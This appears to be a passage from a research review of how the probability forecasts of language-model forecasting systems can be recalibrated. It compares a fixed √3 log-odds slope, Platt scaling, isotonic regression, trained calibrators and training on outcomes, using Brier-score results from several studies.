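The fixed slope of √3 lowered the score by 5.6%, almost as much as values fitted, for each question, on the benchmark's other questions. Values fitted on a different benchmark achieved a little over half the improvement. Choosing √3 in advance avoided overfitting, so this is a fairer test than one that uses a slope picked afterwards. But Alur and colleagues give no margin of error for the improvement.

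They also report a score of 0.1076 for the complete system, which includes a supervising agent that looks up facts on which the ten runs disagree. That agent alone lowered the score to 0.1125, so it's unclear how much √3 adds when the agent is also used.

Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. This is because the formula barely changes forecasts near 50%, and forecasts near 0% or 100% have little room to improve under the Brier score.

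The correction also affected the comparison with people. The median superforecaster forecast scored 0.1110, which was better than the uncorrected average of the ten runs and worse than the corrected one, though the second difference was within the noise. Alur and colleagues also corrected the human forecasts. With their best slope, 1.72, the superforecasters still scored slightly worse than the AIA Forecaster did with a slope of √3. The best slope for the AIA Forecaster was 2.27.

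The superforecasters' result is evidence against the theory that training on human feedback causes the hedging. People don't go through that training, yet their median forecasts improved with almost exactly the same push, so something else must account for at least part of the effect. One possibility is that a median of about eight people's forecasts doesn't fully combine what they know. Another is that the likelier outcome may have happened unusually often, since all the forecasts date from the same week and many of the outcomes depend on the same few weeks of news.

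Alur and colleagues give two examples of o3's hedging, which support their view to different degrees. In one, the model had to forecast whether an index of American corporate bonds would rise over a month. It noted that the index rises in about 61% of months, started from 62%, and cut this to 60% because of various risks. The index rose, but one success is no evidence that the model should have been more confident. Its forecast was already very close to the historical frequency, and multiplying the log odds by √3 would have moved it further away, to 67%.

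The other question was whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The model calculated that a record that had lasted 14 years had about a 0.13% chance of falling in any given week, then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks. At that weekly rate, the chance of a new record within four weeks was only about 0.5%. Unless the Olympics that summer made a new record much more likely, the model really was hedging, and the √3 correction would have improved its forecast by raising it to 99.8%.

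### A test where √3 hurt

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the same slope to a newer system. (This Yuan is not the Yuan who worked on the FORECAST benchmark.) They gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and had it forecast 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. They also had it forecast related questions, such as each question's negation, to check whether its answers were consistent. The negation error in the table is the average squared difference between 1 and the sum of the probabilities given to an event and its negation.

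| Method | Brier score | Negation error |
|---|---|---|
| One run, uncorrected | 0.1517 | 0.0468 |
| One run with a slope of √3 | 0.1542 | 0.0756 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1417 | 0.0112 |
| Smallest change that makes related forecasts consistent | 0.1474 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 asked to make them consistent | 0.1577 | 0 |

The slope worsened the Brier score by 1.7% and raised the negation error by 61%. Yuan and colleagues don't report whether the change in the Brier score was larger than chance would produce, but the 5.6% improvement clearly didn't carry over.

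The best-supported explanation is averaging. Alur and colleagues applied a factor of √3 to an average of ten runs. Yuan and colleagues also describe their input as an average, but its uncorrected score is that of a single run, and their formula uses the single-run forecast. For one expert, Neyman and Roughgarden's formula gives a factor of 1, which leaves the forecast unchanged.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that an average also tends to be too cautious because the probability scale stops at 0% and 100%, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. Suppose the right forecast is 90%, and two runs miss it by equal amounts in log-odds, giving 97.2% and 70%. Their average probability is 83.6%, and correcting it to 90% takes a slope of 1.35 on the log-odds. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities avoids this problem.

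A single run has the opposite problem, because none of its random error has been averaged out and a steep slope magnifies it. If runs err independently, averaging ten of them removes nine tenths of the variance. The fall in GPT-5.1's score from 0.1517 for a single run to 0.1417 for the average then implies, roughly, that one run typically differs from the long-run average by about 10 percentage points. The same calculation for o3 gives about 7. Near 50%, a slope of √3 multiplies small differences by 1.73, which triples their variance. It would do much less harm to an average of ten runs, whose random error is only about a third as large.

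Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A test would need only the score of GPT-5.1's ten-run average with √3 and the score of a single o3 run with √3, but neither paper reports them.

The mix of questions may also matter. Yuan and colleagues averaged the score for prediction-market questions with the score for questions from databases, so the 243 market questions counted for half the result. In the earlier test, only 76 of the 498 questions came from markets. If GPT-5.1 is overconfident on market questions and underconfident on economic data, as Murphy found for another model, the newer test gave much more weight to questions on which √3 does harm. Neither paper reports the effect of √3 by source, so this explanation is also untested.

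The systems also used different models and prompts. GPT-5.1's prompt included a warning that the scoring would penalize overconfidence. That warning doesn't easily explain the failure, because it should have made the model more cautious and √3 more useful. Newer models may hedge less, but no experiment has compared o3 and GPT-5.1 on the same questions with the same prompt and slope.

Leaked outcomes could have favoured √3 in the earlier test, since making forecasts more extreme improves the score when a model has the answer but still gives a cautious probability. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of their search results contained later information. Removing every response that their checker flagged only raised the uncorrected Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Leakage is therefore an unlikely explanation, although they didn't repeat the comparison of corrections without those responses.

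Language models don't always hedge. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), forecasts were too confident that events would happen, and correcting them helped every method tested on both sets of questions. On one set, PolyGym, the fitted slope was 0.562 and the intercept was −0.508. That correction turns 70% into 49%, whereas a slope of √3 would have turned it into 81%. It only lowers 30% to 27%. The fitted values were substantially different on the other set. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) had already examined when an average forecast should be made less extreme rather than more extreme. For language models, the answer seems to depend on the system and the questions.

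### Probabilities that no longer add up

The increase in negation error follows from the arithmetic. Suppose a model gives 55% to an event and, when asked separately, 55% to its negation, for a total of 110%. A slope of √3 raises both to 58.6%, so the total becomes 117% and the squared error rises from 0.010 to 0.030. The slope nearly triples the squared error when probabilities are near 50%, but can reduce it when they are closer to 0% and 100%, which is probably why the overall increase was 61% rather than 200%.

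A slope alone doesn't create this kind of inconsistency. If the model had said 60% and 40%, the corrected forecasts would be 66.9% and 33.1%, which still sum to 100%. An intercept does create it. For example, adding −0.5 to the log-odds turns 60% into 47.6% and 40% into 28.8%, which sum to 76%. A forecaster who uses an intercept should therefore correct only one version of the question and subtract the result from 100% to get the other.

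With three or more outcomes, even a slope alone stops the probabilities from summing to 100%. If three candidates each have a one-in-three chance of winning, a slope of √3 lowers each probability to 23.1%, because each is below 50%. The three then sum to 69%, although one of the candidates has to win.

In Yuan and colleagues' test, the error for such groups of outcomes fell by 4.9%. This could happen if the original forecasts often summed to far more than 100%. For example, four outcomes at 35% each sum to 140%, and the √3 correction lowers the total to 102%. In that case, two errors would have happened to cancel, but Yuan and colleagues don't say whether the original totals were too high or too low.

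When a question has several outcomes, it is better to correct their probabilities together. Wang and colleagues' method raises each probability to the power of the slope and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Three equal probabilities then stay equal. Forecasts of 50%, 30% and 20% become 62%, 26% and 13%, which sum to 100% apart from rounding. Correcting each one separately would have given 50%, 19% and 8%, which sum to only 77%.

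Multiplying the log-odds by a slope can't fix forecasts that are in the wrong order. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a model that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and the chance of winning by at least 5% at 50%. The second event can't be more likely than the first. A slope of √3 changes the forecasts to 33% and 50%, which widens the contradiction from 10 points to 17. Across their questions, violations of this kind grew by 5.3%.

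### Training the "Yes" token instead

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise GPT-5.1's written forecasts. For each question, the smaller model reads a group of about seven related questions, with GPT-5.1's forecast and reasoning for each. It answers "Yes" or "No" without any reasoning of its own, and its token probabilities for those two answers give the revised forecast.

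Ordinary post-training would make the answer probability a poor forecast, but here the training applies the Brier score directly to that probability. This score makes up about a third of the training loss, and the rest penalizes inconsistent forecasts and large departures from GPT-5.1's original numbers.

The revised forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.1375 over three training runs, 9.3% better than a single GPT-5.1 run. The negation error fell by 89%, the error for groups of outcomes by 90%, and violations of order by 83%.

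Most of the improvement depended on the reasoning. When Yuan and colleagues trained the model on only the questions and GPT-5.1's probabilities, the improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. A logit adjustment uses even less information, just one probability per question. A model that reads the reasoning can treat a well-argued 70% differently from a careless one, so it can improve resolution as well as calibration.

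The related questions mattered much less for accuracy. Replacing them with nine more runs of the same question still improved the Brier score by 8.9%, and removing the penalty for inconsistency barely changed the score. Both changes made the forecasts much less consistent. Someone who cares only about accuracy may not need the trained model, because the average of ten GPT-5.1 runs scored 0.1417, and the difference from the trained model's 0.1375 was within the noise.

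## What fitted corrections have done to forecast accuracy

The slope of √3 improved one system's forecasts and worsened another's, so a correction chosen in advance may make forecasts worse. Fitting the slope and intercept to resolved questions reduces that risk if the new questions resemble the resolved ones. Under that condition, fitted corrections have helped badly calibrated forecasts a lot and good ones very little, but they have often made forecasts worse when the questions differed.

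### Two early gains

Metaculus applied Platt scaling to the forecasts that bots submitted to its tournaments in the first half of 2025. The average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, and both gains were statistically significant.

A gain of 0.016 is large. A correction can't remove more than the calibration part of the Brier score, so that part must have been at least 0.016 before the correction. The square root of 0.016 is about 0.13, so the bots' forecasts typically missed the true frequencies by at least about 13 percentage points.

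Some of the gain could be an illusion if Metaculus scored each correction on the questions used to fit it. The averages alone don't show whether it did. Even a statistically significant gain could be partly illusory, because fitting two numbers to a set of questions improves the score on that set even when the forecasts need no correction. With 100 independent questions and chances of 30% or 70%, the apparent gain from fitting alone would be about 0.004, so most of the 0.016 gain would still be real.

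In 2024, Phan and colleagues used Platt scaling on a forecasting system called 539. Its Brier score on 177 Metaculus questions fell from 0.0999, which was worse than the human crowd's 0.0952, to 0.0934, which was better.

But nobody had corrected the crowd's forecasts, though Alur and colleagues later corrected the superforecasters' forecasts. If Platt scaling had improved the crowd's forecasts by the same amount, the crowd would have scored 0.0887 and been ahead again.

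The lead was also too small to mean much. If the system and the crowd typically differed by ten percentage points, the standard error of the difference in their scores would be roughly 0.0045, more than twice the lead. The forecasting researcher Danny Halawi reported that the result did not hold on a different set of questions. Critics also suspected that some of the news articles the system retrieved were published after the forecast date.

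### How much a correction could repair

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of newer models' error a correction could remove under ideal conditions. Each question gives the model a hypothesis about a biology experiment. A typical hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cells. The model reads up to 16 results from other experiments and writes the probability that a held-out experiment supports the hypothesis. There are 2,000 test questions in each of three areas: the effects of drugs on genes, the genes that cancer cells need to grow, and links between genetic variants and human traits.

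For each model in each area, they fitted a slope and intercept on a random half of the questions, applied them to the other half, and then swapped the halves. The table shows Brier scores averaged over the three areas.

| Model | Written probability | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering directly | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning first | 0.297 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 |
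| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Always saying 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Before correction, all four models did worse than always forecasting 50%, even though their forecasts contained useful information. Claude Opus 5, for example, gave a supported hypothesis a higher probability than an unsupported one 75% of the time. Its probabilities were too low, though, and the correction mostly fixed this.

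One likely reason is that Igoe and colleagues balanced the questions so that exactly half of the hypotheses were supported. If such hypotheses usually fail in real research, a low base rate is sensible in general but wrong for this test. The fitted intercept would then be correcting for the artificial even split, and it would make forecasts too high in an ordinary laboratory. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly. It also made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

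The gain varied widely between areas. For Claude Opus 5, the correction lowered the Brier score from 0.338 to 0.223 on drug effects and from 0.292 to 0.179 on cancer genes, but only from 0.202 to 0.197 on genetic variants. Someone who had tested only genetic variants would have concluded that the model barely needed correcting.

Igoe and colleagues treat these figures as a bound on what a correction can achieve. They don't present the correction as ready for use, because fitting it requires outcomes from the same area. A forecaster who has a thousand such outcomes can follow the same procedure, but the results on future questions will usually be worse, because random halves come from the same period and have the same base rate.

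### When the new questions are different

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* splits its data in a way that is closer to real use. It fits corrections on 1,917 Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved between April and July 2025, then tests them on 1,614 questions from the same platforms that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. It also tests them on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. All the corrections start from probabilities the model wrote out. The last column of the table shows results for the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, a small model that reads the question as well as the forecast.

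| Model and test questions | Written | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, same platforms | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, same platforms | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.138 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-32B, same platforms | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3-8B, same platforms | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.141 | 0.137 |
| Qwen3-32B, Kalshi | 0.238 | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.228 |
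| Qwen3-8B, Kalshi | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.235 |

On the original platforms, Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved every model. On Kalshi, both made Qwen3-32B worse and did nothing for Qwen3-8B.

The version of Platt scaling in this test multiplies the probability instead of the log-odds, which is the mistake Kull and colleagues warned about. That may be why isotonic regression, which uses only the order of the forecasts, did clearly better for Qwen3-8B. But isotonic regression also failed on Kalshi, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the failure there.

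A difference in base rates is a more likely cause, and it seems to have done even more damage in another test. In *CHAIN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six corrections on eight sets of forecasting questions. They used GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all now very old. For four of the sets, they fitted each correction on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. For the other four, they fitted it on the first four sets combined. The table shows averages over all models and sets.

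| Correction | Brier score | Log score | Right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.253 | 0.721 | 61.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.237 | 0.671 | 61.5% |
| Platt scaling | 0.267 | 0.741 | 54.4% |
| Beta calibration | 0.266 | 0.739 | 53.1% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.267 | 0.786 | 52.9% |
| Venn-Abers prediction | 0.266 | 0.738 | 52.9% |

On yes-or-no questions, the sixth method, Dirichlet calibration, is the same as beta calibration. Only temperature scaling helped. It is also the only one of the six that leaves a 50% forecast unchanged, so it can't learn the overall share of events that happen.

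Results for the separate sets, from another round of fitting in the same paper, show what probably went wrong. After Platt scaling, GPT-4o mini, Gemini and DeepSeek were each on the right side of 50% for 42.19% of the questions on clinical trial outcomes. They also matched exactly on the other three unfamiliar sets, at 46.88%, 44.53% and 39.84%. Three different models are very unlikely to match four times by chance, but they would match if the correction had pushed every forecast in a set to the same side of 50%. In that case, figures below 50% mean that the forecasts favored the less common outcome in each set.

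Suppose 70% of the events in the fitting set happened and the model's forecasts contained almost no information. Platt scaling would turn every forecast into roughly 70%. On new questions where only 42% of the events happen, the Brier score would be (0.70 − 0.42)² + 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.322. This is close to the average of 0.333 for Liu and colleagues' models on the unfamiliar sets after Platt scaling, up from 0.250 without it. Temperature scaling would have moved these uninformative forecasts towards 50% and scored about 0.25 whatever the base rate.

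In that round of fitting, temperature scaling improved 20 of the 24 combinations of model and question set, and Platt scaling improved 2. Platt scaling hurt even on most of the familiar sets, which is odd because a sound fit should have helped there. The test is therefore better evidence about the danger of a wrong base rate than about Platt scaling in general. Estienne and colleagues found that intercepts were useful when the task stayed the same.

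Liu and colleagues' own system, CHAIN, scored 0.202. It builds a graph of causes and effects from dated documents and combines that evidence with the model's forecast. Part of its advantage comes from this extra information, although they present it as a better way to calibrate. The calibration part of the Brier score fell by 0.031 and the resolution part rose by 0.019, both improvements. A correction based on the forecast alone could not have raised the resolution.

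### A correction that reads the question

The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator also uses extra information, but much less of it. It takes only the question and another model's written forecast, and it is built on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that needs little compute to run. It outputs a mixture of beta distributions over possible values of the event's probability. A beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). For example, α = 30 and β = 20 give the same mean of 60% as α = 3 and β = 2, but the second distribution is much wider. The mean of the mixture is the corrected forecast, and the mixture's width indicates how uncertain that forecast is.

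The calibrator can't learn from outcomes alone how wide its distribution should be, because the log score depends only on the mean. Training therefore also rewards it for matching human forecasts, which are individual users' forecasts on Metaculus and the market's prices at different times on Polymarket. The spread of the Metaculus forecasts shows how much users disagree, while the spread of the Polymarket prices shows how much the price moved over time.

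On the original platforms, the calibrator beat isotonic regression by only 0.002 to 0.004. Some of that gain may come from more data, since the calibrator trained on 7,824 questions and the ordinary corrections used 1,917. Its advantage was larger on Kalshi, at 0.016 for Qwen3-32B and 0.023 for Qwen3-8B. A model that reads the question can treat an election differently from a product launch, so it depends less on the overall base rate.

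The calibrator can also change the order of the forecasts. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an event that happened a higher forecast than one that didn't 72.3% of the time, and the calibrator raised this to 74.2%. Training the calibrator on outcomes without human forecasts raised it to 73.2%.

The question itself was surprisingly informative. A version of the calibrator that never saw a forecast scored 0.140, slightly better than Qwen3-32B after Platt scaling. Giving the calibrator the original model's reasoning hardly changed its score. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5.1, by contrast, most of the gain depended on the reasoning. Their revising model may have used the reasoning better because it was much larger.

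The same tests include a rare comparison of written and answer probabilities on real forecasting questions.

| Model | Brier score, written | Brier score, answer probability | Ranking, written | Ranking, answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.265 | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.232 | 66.1% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.222 | 63.3% | 61.9% |

The last two columns show how often an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't. By the Brier score, the answer probabilities were far worse than the written ones, because reasoning before the answer had made them extreme. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* compares the two without correcting them, but a correction might have removed most of the difference, since the answer probabilities ranked the events about as well as the written ones.

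### Adding a model to an existing forecast

When a market price is already available, a language model can be useful even if its own forecasts are worse. Let g be the market's forecast, m the model's forecast and y the outcome, and suppose a forecaster moves from g towards m by a fraction λ:

combined forecast = g + λ(m − g)

Expanding the square in the Brier score gives the improvement over the market:

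improvement = 2λ × average of (y − g)(m − g) − λ² × average of (m − g)²

The first average is positive if events tend to happen more often than the market's forecast implies when the model's forecast is higher, and less often when the model's forecast is lower. Suppose this average is 0.01 and the two forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, which makes the second average 0.04. Replacing the market's forecast with the model's (λ = 1) worsens the Brier score by 0.02. Moving the market's forecast a quarter of the way toward the model's (λ = 0.25) improves the score by 0.0025.

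In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) collected 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model, and added forecasts from four language models. The outside forecasts scored 0.0757 after recalibration, and the best language model scored 0.0946 (lower is better). The combined outside and language model forecasts scored 0.0732, an improvement of 0.0025, or 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%), over the outside forecasts alone.

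The method, called a competence gate, uses resolved questions to learn a weight for each model and for the outside forecast. Each source of questions has its own weights, but the weights for sources with few questions stay close to a shared set, much as in Murphy's hierarchical Platt scaling. Isotonic regression, fitted on earlier outcomes, then corrects the combined forecast. This correction lowered the score from 0.0741 to 0.0732, about a third of the total improvement. Several more flexible ways of combining forecasts did about as well.

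| Source of questions | Number | Recalibrated outside forecast | With language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 |
| ForecastBench crowd | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 |
| INFER, a crowd forecasting site | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 |
| FRED, an economic database | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 |
| Yahoo Finance | 95 | 0.2418 | 0.2415 |

The models added almost nothing to Polymarket prices or to statistical forecasts of share prices. On market and crowd questions, their combined weight was 20% for the quarter with the fewest participants and 3% for the quarter with the most. Prices in busy markets probably already reflect most of what a language model could find.

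These results come from the questions Tiwari and colleagues used to develop the method. On 1,173 later questions they had set aside, the gain was similar, at 0.0023, but the confidence interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049. The forecasts were also retrospective, so the models may have had access to some outcomes. A small benefit is likely, but these data don't establish it.

### Training on outcomes instead

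Developers with access to a model's weights and enough resolved questions can train the model directly on outcomes. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with a strictly proper reward, 1 minus the squared error of its written probability. They also used the log score to train a version that outputs a number directly.

| Version of Qwen3-30B-A3B | Brier score | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
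| Untrained, answering directly | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| Trained to write a probability | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Trained to reason, then write a probability | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Trained to output a number | 0.177 | 0.171 |

Platt scaling alone gave over 70% of the improvement that came from training the model to write a probability. The rest of training's gain was better resolution, which only training could provide. Applying a correction after training added very little.

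Training helped much less in an unfamiliar area. Igoe and colleagues trained the number-output version on two areas and tested it on the third. It kept 58–86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in resolution. Even the calibration improvement may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses in each area were supported.

| Area left out of training | Model trained on the other two areas | Untrained model with a correction fitted in the area |
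|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.254 | 0.245 |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.234 | 0.209 |
| Genetic variants | 0.299 | 0.240 |

The correction performed best in all three areas. Each fit used 1,000 questions of the relevant kind, while the 64,000 questions in the training data were of a different kind.

The Metaculus and Polymarket tests also compare fitted corrections with training. OpenForecaster-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B trained mostly on open-ended questions about the news, with rewards for accuracy and the Brier score. Future-as-a-label-32B is a version of Qwen3-32B trained with the log score on 5,120 yes-or-no questions.

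| Model | Written | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.141 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.137 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.134 |

Isotonic regression reduced the trained models' leads from 0.028 and 0.021 to 0.002 and 0.003, so training had mostly improved calibration. OpenForecaster still gained from a correction, perhaps because rewarding accuracy encourages overconfidence or because it had trained on a different kind of question. Platt scaling did not help Future-as-a-label. On Kalshi, that model scored 0.258, worse than the untrained Qwen3-32B at 0.238, so training on outcomes, like a correction, can fail on unfamiliar questions.

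Larger training efforts can improve more than calibration. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained an agent, built from a model called Inkling 2 Small, to research questions and forecast the answers. Fitting a slope and intercept could not teach a small model to do research. Since prediction sites had too few good questions, Mantic used language models to generate 45,000 from the news. On 200 later questions with numerical answers, the agent was about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast. But the agent forecasts a whole distribution for each number, so its results can't be compared directly with the Brier scores here.

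Mantic found that outcomes are a noisy training signal. In a simulation, an overconfident forecast beat a calibrated one 60% of the time, although the calibrated forecast scored better on average. The same happens with yes-or-no questions. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecast of 95% beats one of 80% four times out of five, but its average log score is 0.64 instead of 0.50, where lower is better.

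To reduce the noise, Mantic also rewards the agent for forecasts close to those of a group of frontier models. If the group is biased, this biases the agent's forecasts too. Suppose the true chance is 80%, the group forecasts 70%, and the two rewards have equal weight. The reward is highest for a forecast of 75%, which leaves an error that a correction fitted afterwards could remove.

### Gains and losses compared

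The table lists changes in the Brier score from corrections fitted on separate data or fixed in advance. A minus sign means the forecasts improved. The row for token probabilities comes from Xie and colleagues' test on exam questions, because none of the forecasting studies in this section fitted a correction to token probabilities.

| Raw probability | Source of the correction | Test questions | Change in Brier score |
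|---|---|---|---|
| Written, Claude Opus 5 | Platt scaling on biology experiments | Same areas | −0.077 |
| Written, Claude Sonnet 4 | Platt scaling on Metaculus and Polymarket | Same platforms, later | −0.017 |
| Written, Qwen3-32B | Platt scaling on Metaculus and Polymarket | Kalshi | +0.013 |
| Written, three older models | Temperature scaling on four question sets | The same four and four new ones | −0.016 |
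| Written, three older models | Platt scaling on four question sets | The same four and four new ones | +0.014 |
| Written, after training on outcomes (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | Platt scaling on biology experiments | Same areas | −0.001 |
| Written, after training on outcomes (Future-as-a-label-32B) | Platt scaling on Metaculus and Polymarket | Same platforms, later | +0.001 |
| Written, average of ten o3 runs | Slope fixed at √3 | ForecastBench, 2024 | −0.006 |
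| Written, one GPT-5.1 run | Slope fixed at √3 | ForecastBench, 2026 | +0.003 |
| Token, Llama-2-7b-Chat | Temperature fitted on general instructions | Exam questions | −0.018 |
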